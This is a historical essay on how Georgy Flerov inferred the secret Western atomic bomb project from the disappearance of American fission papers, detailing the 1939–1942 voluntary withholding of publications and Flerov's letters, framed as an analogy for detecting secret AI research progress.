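# How the Soviet Union detected the Western atomic bomb project, and what that suggests about detecting secret AI progress

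## What physicists knew about uranium before the papers stopped

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States developed the atomic bomb in secret, and they kept the work from the Soviet Union even after it became their ally in June 1941. Soviet agents in London nevertheless obtained British documents on a uranium bomb that autumn. A few months later Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who knew nothing of those documents, noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on uranium fission and concluded that the research had become secret. The episode can help us judge whether outsiders can recognise a secret programme from the traces that reach them. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, because a company could speed up its research with its own models and tell nobody.

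Missing papers are informative only to a reader who knows what the journals would normally contain. Flerov knew because he had worked on uranium himself, and until 1940 the subject had been about as public as any in physics.

### Fission and the chain reaction

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, and identified barium among the products. A barium nucleus is little more than half as heavy as a uranium nucleus, and no nuclear reaction known at the time removed so much mass at once. Early in 1939, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process called fission. Each fission releases about 200 million electron volts, roughly fifty million times the energy from burning a carbon atom.

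A splitting nucleus also throws out neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In early 1939, Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris and the group around Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard at Columbia University in New York both looked for these neutrons. Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret* that the measurement was hard because the experimenters had to pick out a few fission neutrons from the many they were using to cause fission. The Columbia group estimated about two neutrons per fission and the Paris group between three and four, while the true figure is about 2.5.

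Whether a chain reaction is possible depends on k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. After n generations, one fission has led to kⁿ new fissions in that generation. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k were 2, about 81 generations would be enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium. A fission releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, but k is always well below that because some neutrons escape through the surface, and impurities and the uranium itself absorb others without fission. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, and the smallest amount that can sustain the reaction is called the critical mass.

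A bomb needs uranium with a far higher share of uranium-235 than is found in nature. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Niels Bohr suggested in February 1939 that slow neutrons split only the rarer isotope, and a year later Alfred Nier at the University of Minnesota separated enough uranium-235 to confirm it (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986). Uranium-238 splits only under fast neutrons, and it absorbs neutrons at certain intermediate speeds without splitting. Chemical methods cannot separate the two isotopes, because they behave identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by little more than one per cent.

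A reactor, which releases energy steadily, does not need the isotopes to be separated if it contains a moderator. This is a material made of light atoms, such as graphite or heavy water, that slows neutrons when they collide with those atoms. Slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235, and if slowed enough, they move below the speeds at which uranium-238 is most likely to capture them. The moderator itself must absorb almost no neutrons.

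Some capture still takes place in a reactor, and it opens a second road to a bomb. Uranium-238 takes in a neutron and becomes uranium-239, which has a half-life of about 23 minutes. Two successive radioactive decays then turn it into a new element:

uranium-238 + neutron → uranium-239 → neptunium-239 → plutonium-239

Plutonium-239 splits under slow neutrons, as uranium-235 does. Because it is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it by ordinary chemical means.

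Much of this was in print by the middle of 1940. Weart lists what was still unpublished: that carbon works as a moderator, that a reactor can make fissionable plutonium, and that it is possible to isolate enough uranium-235 for a bomb, which Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out in Britain that spring. Someone who relied on the journals could see that a bomb was conceivable, but would have found little to suggest that anyone could build one soon.

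### How public the subject was

News of fission spread by conversation, telegram and newspaper. Bohr brought it to Princeton on 16 January 1939, and ten days later he and Fermi discussed it at a conference in Washington. The *Physical Review* of 15 February published confirmations from four American laboratories. Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, read about fission in the *San Francisco Chronicle* during a haircut and, according to Badash and colleagues, ran out before the barber had finished. By the end of February a science news service was offering American editors a story about an explosive chain reaction.

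Turner (1940), a physicist at Princeton, reviewed the whole field of nuclear fission in *Reviews of Modern Physics*. Nearly one hundred papers had appeared by the time he wrote, on 6 December 1939, according to the official American account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945). Turner's bibliography, reproduced in *Louis Turner’s Review of Published Work on Nuclear Fission, 1934-1940* (Ptak, 2013), has 133 entries, of which 104 date from 1939, or more than two a week. The *Physical Review* published 39 of them, or between three and four a month, while *Nature* published 26, the French *Comptes Rendus* 18 and the German *Naturwissenschaften* 14.

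These figures are the best available baseline for judging the later silence, but they come from an exceptional year, when physicists everywhere were repeating a new and spectacular experiment with apparatus they already owned. Smyth writes that by June 1940 the principal facts about fission had been discovered and made known, so some decline in publication was to be expected even without secrecy. The war had also reduced publication by then, because scientists in Britain, France and Germany held back work on fission after September 1939, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union went on publishing almost as before. *Nature*, *Comptes Rendus* and *Naturwissenschaften* had together carried 58 of Turner's 104 entries. In 1940 readers were left with largely the *Physical Review* to watch.

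According to Badash and colleagues, the possibility of a uranium weapon was also common knowledge in 1939. They found that most nuclear physicists gave it little thought because they supposed that the next generation would build any such weapon.

### Fission research in the Soviet Union

Soviet physicists followed this work, but foreign results reached them late. Soviet nuclear physics was not very strong, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. A cyclotron begun in the early 1930s did not run normally until the end of 1940. Only three of Turner's 104 entries for 1939 have Soviet authors, but he cited nothing from Russian-language journals for that year, so his list understates Soviet work.

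The work centred on Leningrad, where Igor Kurchatov led research on uranium at Abram Ioffe's Physico-Technical Institute. Around April 1939, Kurchatov and others sent letters on uranium to the Academy of Sciences. Weart says the French estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, published that month, may have prompted the letters. Flerov and Lev Rusinov measured the neutrons themselves. According to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, the theorists Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton calculated in 1939 and 1940 that a chain reaction could run in uranium slightly enriched in uranium-235 and mixed with heavy hydrogen or graphite. They also worked out conditions for an explosion.

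Soviet physicists published as freely as the Americans did. *Ya B Zeldovich and nuclear power* (Ponomarev, 2014) lists two of their papers in the main Soviet physics journal in 1939 and 1940. In August 1940, Zeldovich and Khariton (1940) published a long survey, *Деление и цепной распад урана* (the fission and chain decay of uranium), which described the experiments of Frisch, Meitner and Joliot.

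That year Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without any incoming neutron. Petrzhak and Flerov (1993) recall in *Spontaneous fission of uranium* that Bohr and John Wheeler had estimated from theory that uranium might do this with a half-life on the order of 10²² years. The process is so slow that even a large sample yields few events. The American chemist Willard Libby looked for it and found nothing, but Flerov and Petrzhak detected it with more sensitive apparatus. The *Physical Review* printed their short notice (Flerov and Petrjak, 1940, in the journal's spelling) in July 1940, just as American physicists were arranging to keep their own fission papers out of the same journal.

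An article in the *New York Times* helped to get the Soviet state involved in uranium research. On 5 May 1940 William Laurence reported on the paper's front page that uranium-235 promised to be an enormous source of power. George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, sent the article to his father in the Soviet Union, the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, who pressed the Academy of Sciences to act. That summer the Academy set up a Uranium Commission. Its programme covered prospecting and mining, isotope separation and new equipment, and its aim was to use fission energy in the national economy. On 1 June 1941 Vladimir Vernadsky was still complaining in his diary that the physicists preferred nuclear theory to the practical task of extracting uranium-235.

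In October 1940 Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel, working in Kharkov, filed a secret application with the People's Commissariat of Defence for the use of uranium as an explosive and a poison. They proposed to separate several masses of uranium with walls that absorbed neutrons, then blow the walls away with an ordinary charge. With Fritz Lange they also submitted a design for a centrifuge to separate the isotopes. Maslov then bypassed the reviewers and wrote to Marshal Timoshenko in February 1941. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) said that a cubic metre of uranium oxide could yield as much energy as the Dnieper dam produced in 25 years, that it could drive aircraft over almost unlimited distances, and that uranium-235 would very probably serve as an explosive of unprecedented force. He asked for a special laboratory and wrote that his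 evidence came mainly from foreign research.

No government decision followed. Shpinel (2002) recalled in *Remarks on the paper by G A Goncharov and L D Ryabev* that the Commissariat refused all three of the group's applications in 1941. One institute doubted that a nuclear explosion was possible. The chief reviewer was Vitaly Khlopin, chairman of the Uranium Commission. He ended his opinion, *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences* (Khlopin, 1941), with the problem of separating isotopes in the quantities that practical work would require. Zeldovich and Khariton had also pointed out that a bomb has to pass from below the critical mass to above it about as fast as the neutrons multiply, which they thought hardly feasible.

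Shpinel argued sixty years later that Soviet work on a bomb could have begun two years earlier, and without foreign help, if the reviewers had accepted the proposals. He was defending his own application, and he conceded that nobody at the time had a method for separating enough uranium-235. The weapons historians German Goncharov and Lev Ryabev also considered the design flawed, because no material would make walls both compact and fully opaque to neutrons. Shpinel replied that partial absorption might have been enough and that only an experiment could have settled it. The reviewers did underrate the centrifuge, which became the usual way to enrich uranium, though only decades later. The Ministry of Defence granted the certificates in December 1946, after the American bombs had removed the main doubt.

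Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and fission research stopped. Many of the researchers joined the army, the leading institutes of Moscow and Leningrad moved east, and most physicists took up war work. Kurchatov turned to protecting ships from mines. Uranium was a low priority. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that, until then, a fission weapon had been assumed to be out of reach for the foreseeable future. Soviet officials had heard the case for a bomb, but their own experts had advised against it, mainly because they thought it impractical. Evidence that another country was seriously trying to build one would bear directly on that judgement.

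### Chronology, 1938 to 1949

The US Army created the Manhattan Engineer District, the organisation that built the bomb, in August 1942. By then, American physicists had been withholding papers for about two years. Flerov had written to Stalin that April, so whatever he had detected predated the Manhattan Project in the strict sense. *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb* (Goncharov and Ryabev, 2001) dates the first bombs to six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and the first Soviet bomb to four years after that.

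| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann find barium in bombarded uranium; Meitner and Frisch recognise fission |
| March–April 1939 | Groups in Paris and New York publish evidence that fission releases neutrons |
| September 1939 | War begins; British, French and German scientists withhold fission work |
| January 1940 | Turner's review of the fission literature appears |
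| June 1940 | American physicists and editors begin to withhold fission papers systematically |
| July 1940 | The *Physical Review* prints Flerov and Petrzhak's notice on spontaneous fission |
| Summer 1940 | The Soviet Academy of Sciences sets up the Uranium Commission |
| February 1941 | Maslov asks Timoshenko for a military uranium laboratory |
| June 1941 | Germany invades the Soviet Union; Soviet fission research stops |
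| July 1941 | The British MAUD report concludes that a uranium bomb is feasible |
| Autumn 1941 | Soviet agents in London obtain documents on the British project |
| April 1942 | Flerov writes to Stalin |
| August 1942 | The US Army creates the Manhattan Engineer District |
| September 1942 | The State Defence Committee, the small body under Stalin that ran the Soviet war effort, orders uranium research to resume |
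| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| July–August 1945 | The United States tests a plutonium bomb in New Mexico, then bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| December 1946 | The first Soviet reactor starts up in Moscow |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |

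## How American fission papers came to be withheld, 1939 to 1942

American physicists voluntarily began withholding their fission papers in mid-1940, after a first attempt failed in 1939. Leo Szilard led the first attempt and prompted much of the second. He had worried about the problem since 1933, five years before fission was discovered. He realised then that a chain reaction might follow if one particle could make a nucleus emit two. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. According to Weart, leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought the reaction unworkable, suspected that Szilard wanted money from his patent, and found the idea of secrecy in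 science alien.

### The attempt of spring 1939

Szilard heard of fission in January 1939 and urged Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" He had concluded that a splitting nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

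On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that neutrons from fission might make possible a chain reaction and, in certain circumstances, bombs. He said that some physicists in New York were considering whether to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed the idea had been dropped, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

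The Columbia group had meanwhile found the same thing. They finished writing up their experiments on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and sent the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold them back. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to accept the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. When news of the French note reached New York, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depends. He also argued that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot would have to agree to secrecy, since Columbia could read his results without revealing its own. Fermi and Szilard put the matter to George Pegram, the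 senior physicist who looked after the group's affairs.

While Pegram thought it over, Szilard and his friends worked out a scheme. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of arrival protected their claim to a discovery. Editors would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled the proposal on 31 March to his friend Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft in Britain promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review*, also agreed to take part. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the attempt.

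Joliot and his colleagues had several reasons to refuse. They too thought a bomb was many years away, since everyone then pictured it as tons of natural uranium. Power from reactors looked much closer, and they might not be able to raise the money to develop it if others published first. They doubted that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees with marginal positions in the Columbia department. Even if all of them kept it, they expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

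They replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They cited a press release of 24 February from Science Service, an American news agency, about neutrons that Richard Roberts's group had detected in Washington. These were delayed neutrons, which the fragments of a nucleus emit some seconds after it splits, and they are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled back that Roberts's work was harmless and that the group had promised to withhold future papers. Joliot answered, "my opinion is to publish now". Smyth attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, sent in before all the Americans had agreed to withhold papers. That may have been the pretext, but Joliot refused again after Szilard had answered the objection, so his other reasons probably mattered more.

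Pegram now judged secrecy hopeless, and Columbia's papers appeared on 15 April, two weeks later than planned. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, which persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn the government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off officially supported research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. A single laboratory outside Szilard's agreement had produced the effect he feared.

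### The papers held back in 1940

War brought secrecy to Britain, France and Germany in September 1939, but the United States was neutral and its government left the question to the physicists. That autumn, after a letter from Albert Einstein, President Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, chaired by Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard asked Briggs to take up secrecy. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publication, because they had not yet made their names and would lose the most. The committee did almost nothing. At its meeting in late April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, who attended as an observer, suggested that the uranium scientists might censor themselves as they thought necessary.

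Szilard had already begun withholding research, starting with his own. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on chain reactions in uranium and carbon, and asked the editor not to print it until further notice. He had calculated how a reactor would behave and found a strong possibility that one could work. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student of Fermi's, to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, although it was already in proof.

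Anderson and Fermi were also measuring how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Carbon seemed to be the only practical moderator for a reactor, and they found that it absorbed few enough neutrons to work. When Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had given up on secrecy a year earlier, changed his mind and asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi agreed.

In late May Louis Turner, the Princeton physicist who had reviewed the fission literature, sent Szilard a paper called "Atomic Energy from U238". In it he predicted the sequence that leads from uranium-238 to the element later named plutonium, and so described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. He thought the idea too speculative to do harm, but was unsure whether to publish. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret and implied that there was an official effort to withhold such work,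 although there was hardly any yet. Turner asked the journal to wait.

The *Physical Review* of 15 June then printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who reported making neptunium, element 93, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step in the sequence that Turner had just agreed to keep quiet. McMillan and Abelson were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not seen the connection with chain reactions. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

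The letter showed a weakness in Szilard's method. He could ask for silence only from people who wrote to him or whom he knew to be working on chain reactions, and an author who did not recognise a result as dangerous had no reason to write to him. The remedy was to have someone read every possibly sensitive paper before it went to press, even if its author suspected nothing.

### Breit's committee

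Gregory Breit, a theorist at the University of Wisconsin who had talked at length with Szilard and Eugene Wigner, had already proposed such a check. Smyth dates the proposal to an April meeting of the Division of Physical Sciences of the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Breit began writing to editors in June, as France was collapsing, and the protests over neptunium helped him win the argument. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, replied that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "in many respects essentially on a war basis".

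Editors sent Breit any paper they were unsure about, either directly or through Luther Eisenhart, who chaired the parent committee. Breit usually posted it to the members of his subcommittee, collected their opinions and told the editor the outcome. If they considered the paper harmless, the journal printed it. Otherwise the journal kept it, and a limited number of people in the field could read the manuscript. Breit promised that the withheld papers would eventually come out with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard had wanted in 1939 to protect priority in much the same way.

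The arrangement was informal. Breit recalled in an interview, *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975), that some colleagues had been sceptical when he first spoke up. His subcommittee officially dealt with the literature on isotopes, because he did not want uranium in its name. He consulted Fermi, Wigner and Harold Urey without official clearance, but left Szilard out because of some prejudice against him. Weart describes the procedure as one that physicists ran without the government. They did start it without the government, and it had no legal force, but Smyth's list of the members includes Briggs, who headed the government's uranium committee and had asked Szilard in April 1940 to keep holding back his reactor paper.

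The parent committee covered every field of possible military interest. Within a year, 237 scientific journals were cooperating with it, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*. A foreign reader would therefore learn nothing about uranium in particular from an announcement that American journals were checking papers.

Few papers were withheld. According to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), in March 1946 Tate listed 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that authors had voluntarily withheld. The president of the American Physical Society, Edward Condon, saw no reason for further delay but advised Tate to check every possible way, given what he called "spy scare hysteria". Many of the papers appeared in the April 1946 issue, including two letters on the discovery of plutonium submitted in January and March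 1941. McMillan, whose neptunium letter had caused the protests, co-wrote the first, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946). The journal printed it with the date of receipt, 28 January 1941, and a note that it had been "voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war". In August 1946 Szilard and the editors were still discussing the final form of his reactor paper, and the Army had asked him to wait.

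### What a reader of the journals could see

Historians have described the effect as abrupt. Weart writes that Breit imposed total censorship within a few weeks, and the Academy's history speaks of an almost total end to publication on nuclear physics. The journals themselves changed more slowly. Ptak (2015) reproduces a partial bibliography of fission papers that William Stephens published in 1948. A count of its *Physical Review* entries, for authors from A to T, comes out as follows:

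| Period | Entries |
|---|---|
| January–June 1940 | 17 |
| July–December 1940 | 17 |
| January–June 1941 | 17 |
| July–December 1941 | 7 |
| 1942 and 1943 | 0 |

Seventeen papers in six months is nearly three a month, not far below the rate of 1939, so someone counting papers would have noticed very little change for a year after Breit's committee began work. The count is rough, because the bibliography is incomplete and includes work from abroad, such as papers by Lise Meitner in Sweden and Edoardo Amaldi's group in Italy. But the pattern fits what the committee was trying to do. It stopped papers on reactors and plutonium but let through a good deal of work on the fragments of fission, such as how far they travel in a gas and which elements they are.

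A specialist could have noticed the change sooner by looking for particular results. The obvious question after the neptunium letter of June 1940 was what neptunium decays into. American chemists found the answer within nine months, but the *Physical Review* did not print it. The journal also printed no figure for how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, although anyone who wanted to build a reactor needed one. Missing results like these are stronger evidence of secrecy than a fall in the number of papers, but only a reader who had thought about the next experiment could notice them.

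The later collapse in numbers had a different main cause, which was that physicists moved to war research and wrote far fewer papers. At the rate of early 1941, the same authors would have contributed 68 papers in 1942 and 1943. Tate's list has 18 for the entire war, some of them from before 1942. Even allowing for papers that never reached his list, most of the missing papers must never have been written. Smyth says that so many physicists moved to war research of one sort or another that the papers referred to Breit soon dwindled almost to nothing. Most of that research had nothing to do with uranium. By November 1941 the government had approved about $300,000 for all its uranium projects, against several million for the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which worked on radar.

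German journals make the silence even harder to interpret, because Germany was still printing fission papers when it had an official uranium programme, while the United States had withheld its own when it had hardly any programme. Scientists in Germany were supposed to withhold fission work from September 1939, but Stephens lists papers by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann on fission products in every year from 1940 to 1943. In 1942 *Naturwissenschaften* printed work by Strassmann and Hahn, and by Kurt Starke, on isolating element 93, which had caused such alarm when the Americans published on it.

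Other signs of secrecy were public. TIME magazine reported during the war that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice, because there was so little new research that was not secret. The same item said that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, including further work on a half-built 4,900-ton cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles. It also said that the Academy and its research council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, to keep data of indirect military significance from the enemy. In 1942 TIME reported that the Academy had called off its annual meeting because most members were too busy with war research, and that nobody had spoken about chemistry or physics at the latest meeting of the American Philosophical Society.

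A foreign reader could therefore learn directly from the magazine that American physics had gone secret. It was less clear which part of physics mattered. The note on Berkeley suggested nuclear research, but a laboratory with a cyclotron could have been doing several kinds of secret work. To connect the general announcements with the specific gaps in the journals, a reader had to know the state of uranium research in 1940, as Flerov did.

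### Secrecy before the bomb programme

The physicists acted because they feared a German bomb. By late April 1940 they had heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had been set aside for uranium research, and German armies overran France while Breit was writing to editors. The United States was doing very little work on a bomb. In February 1940 the Army and Navy provided $6,000 for materials. The first contract under the new National Defense Research Committee, for $40,000, took effect that November and paid for measurements at Columbia. A further $267,000 followed in July 1941. The government did not decide to enlarge and reorganise the work until December 1941, after encouraging reports from Britain and the National Academy.

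About eighteen months passed between the censorship and the decision. Someone who spotted the gaps in late 1940 and concluded that the Americans were building a bomb would have been wrong. The gaps were evidence only that American physicists took the possibility seriously enough to hide their results, which they would have done with or without a large project. By April 1942, when Flerov wrote to Stalin, it was correct to conclude that the Americans were building a bomb, but only because of a decision made in Washington in the meantime.

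Carbon is the clearest example of what the physicists gained by secrecy. Later in 1940 German scientists measured carbon themselves and wrongly found that it absorbed a substantial share of neutrons. They gave it up for deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen found in heavy water, and never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. That claim is hard to test, and it depends on a mistake that nobody in New York could have counted on. Had the Germans measured correctly, secrecy about carbon would have delayed them by only a few months. Secrecy also kept the figure from allies. French physicists who escaped to England were committed to deuterium, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. Soviet scientists also gave carbon little serious thought at first, although Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton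 had included graphite in their calculations.

Withholding papers could also reveal that the Americans were worried, and how much that mattered depended on who noticed. Breit and his colleagues had chosen their policy with Germany in mind. Germany had had official uranium research since 1939, so news of American concern would have added little there, while the carbon figure would have helped a great deal. Soviet physicists had already worked out much of the theory, but Soviet officials had turned down proposals for a bomb because their experts thought one impractical. A sign that leading American physicists disagreed was therefore more useful to the Soviet Union than most of the results the committee withheld.

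## The silence as evidence: Flerov's inference and his letters

Georgy Flerov, who co-discovered spontaneous fission, knew what American physicists ought to have been publishing. By the time he looked for foreign papers on uranium, he had already worked out how a bomb might function and had begun asking for Soviet research to resume. The silence in the journals supported a view he already held, which affects how strong it was as evidence.

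### From Leningrad to Voronezh

Most of the evidence about Flerov's movements comes from his recollections and those of people who knew him. Many of these recollections appear in *Учёные ОИЯИ в Великой Отечественной войне* (JINR scientists in the Great Patriotic War), a lecture about staff of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, where he later ran a laboratory.

In July 1941, a few weeks after the German invasion, Flerov volunteered for the Leningrad militia. He ended up at the Leningrad Air Force Academy, learning to service dive bombers, and in August the academy moved to Yoshkar-Ola, a town north-west of Kazan. He studied the Pe-2 bomber for four months. He asked to go to the front, but his superiors refused. When he could get leave, he calculated chain reactions in the cold reading room of the Optical Institute. His interest had moved from the energy of uranium in general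 to the possibility of an explosion. He wrote to a young physicist, I. S. Panasyuk, that dropping the uranium problem had probably been a mistake, and that Abram Ioffe, the director of the Physico-Technical Institute, was mainly to blame.

At this stage Flerov was worried about Germany. He recalled thinking that if anyone could make an atomic bomb, it would be the Germans, not the Americans, British or French. Germany had a long tradition in nuclear physics, great industrial capacity, stocks of uranium and heavy water, and talented physicists.

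Flerov wrote to the Physico-Technical Institute, which had moved to Kazan, and said that uranium research must resume at once. In November the institute invited him there. His military academy did not normally let cadets travel alone in wartime, and B. I. Brustin, a military engineer, recalled that getting Flerov's travel papers took a week of negotiation and Brustin's personal guarantee. On 20 December 1941 Flerov presented his calculations to a small group from the presidium of the Academy of Sciences, including Ioffe and the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa.

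According to JINR's *Georgy Nikolaevich Flerov*, Flerov argued for research on chain reactions with fast neutrons. A bomb needs these because slow neutrons take too long between one fission and the next, so the uranium would heat up, expand and stop reacting before much of it had split. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes Isai Gurevich, a physicist in the audience, who recalled that the case seemed "very serious and well-grounded" and that work on uranium should resume. But Flerov remembered the academicians telling him that the matter was serious but would take so many people and so much money that they could not possibly continue it during the war.

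While in Kazan, Flerov also looked through the English-language physics journals in a library. He found no mention of spontaneous fission, but he had little time to search.

Flerov finished his course at the end of December with the rank of technician-lieutenant and joined the 90th Independent Reconnaissance Squadron, which was based first at Luhansk and then at Voronezh. Nobody had evacuated the university library in Voronezh, and it still had American physics journals. He went there hoping to find new papers on fission and responses to his own discovery. He recalled finding neither in the latest issues, which had nothing on fission from Britain, France or the United States. He concluded that publication in the field had stopped and, as he later put it, "sounded the alarm."

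Popular accounts tend to begin at this point, although Flerov had been campaigning since the previous autumn. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* (the Russian physicist Georgy Flerov was born in 1913) describes him as a senior lieutenant who wrote to Stalin after foreign magazines reached him "by some quirk of fate". He held a lower rank and had gone to the library on purpose.

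The same article dates Flerov's recall from the front to 1943, as does the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Dyakov (2013), a historian of the Physico-Technical Institute, gives earlier and more exact dates in *ФТИ и первые шаги к атомной бомбе* (the institute and the first steps to the atomic bomb). A government commission agreed on 5 June 1942 to recall Flerov and some other physicists, but deferred his military service only until the end of the year. Ioffe pressed for a full discharge, and Flerov rejoined the institute on 20 August 1942.

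### The letters

Flerov wrote several letters about uranium in 1941 and 1942. Their texts and dates are harder to establish than retellings suggest. He did not make carbon copies. According to the JINR lecture, the originals of his letters to Stalin have not survived, but Dyakov says only that their fate is unclear.

| Recipient | Probable date | Contents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physico-Technical Institute | Autumn 1941 | Asks for uranium research to resume | Flerov's recollection |
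| Stalin | November 1941 | Unknown | The JINR lecture; no text survives |
| Igor Kurchatov | Winter or spring 1942 | Calculations and a sketch of a bomb | Draft article, unpublished at the time |
| Sergei Kaftanov | Winter or spring 1942 | Asks for work on a larger scale than before the war | An extract in print; Kaftanov's recollection |
| Stalin | April 1942 | Proposes a meeting on nuclear research | Flerov's draft |

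The letter to Kurchatov was the most technical. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* says that in the spring of 1942 he sent Kurchatov a draft article, "The Question of Using Inter-atomic Energy", which repeated the main ideas of his Kazan talk. He proposed bringing two hemispheres of uranium-235 together very fast to form a critical mass, and calculated the speed they would need. The accompanying sketch showed a gun-type bomb, in which an ordinary explosive drives one piece of uranium into another.

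Flerov was addressing Zeldovich and Khariton's objection that it was hardly feasible to bring the uranium past its critical mass fast enough. This is easier than they thought. The two pieces have to come together before a stray neutron starts the reaction, because an early start would blow them apart with little energy released. Spontaneous fission, Flerov's own discovery, is one source of stray neutrons, so it affects how fast the pieces must come together. Uranium-235 emits so few that a gun can join the pieces fast enough, and the United States used one in the Hiroshima bomb.

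Flerov liked to say that in 1941 a cadet of the Mozhaisky Air Academy had drawn the design of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The academy was not named after Mozhaisky until 1955, so he was clearly speaking long after the event. He may well have made a drawing for the Kazan seminar, but that does not mean he wrote the letter in 1941. He told a friend that the letter might help to bring back the "prodigal son", Kurchatov, who had left nuclear physics for war work. The museum says he received no reply. Kurchatov nevertheless thought the work spectacular, according to the encyclopedia entry, and Dyakov says the design later went into one of Kurchatov's first reports to the government.

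In his April letter to Stalin, Flerov proposed a meeting on nuclear research. He warned that if the West developed a bomb, the consequences would be so great that there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work in the Soviet Union. It is not clear whether Stalin saw the letter, but one of Flerov's letters to the leadership reached Kaftanov, the State Defence Committee's plenipotentiary for science. Kaftanov recalled visiting Otto Hahn's laboratory in Berlin during the Soviet–German pact, so he already knew what fission was.

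In the published extract from his letter to Kaftanov, Flerov wrote that the first state to make a nuclear bomb could dictate its terms to the world. He also wrote of "half a year" of idleness. Soviet fission research had stopped in June 1941, which suggests he wrote the letter around the turn of the year, possibly before he reached Voronezh. His letters may therefore not all have made the argument about the journals.

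In late 1988, more than 46 years later, Flerov reconstructed the April letter from memory and said he had written it in Yoshkar-Ola, but by April 1942 he had left there and was with his squadron. He may have confused it with the letter he sent Stalin the previous November, when he was still a cadet. German Goncharov published an article in 2000 on distorted versions of Flerov's letters, and his history of the first Soviet bomb, written with Ryabev, lists it as a reference. The surviving draft is good evidence that Flerov urged Stalin in April 1942 to act, but the details of what he saw in the Voronezh library come mainly from his later accounts.

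### What was missing from the journals

Accounts of the episode rest on three observations. Flerov recalled that he found no papers on fission and that nobody had responded to his discovery of spontaneous fission. David Holloway adds, in his history of the Soviet bomb, that the leading fission physicists were not publishing on anything else.

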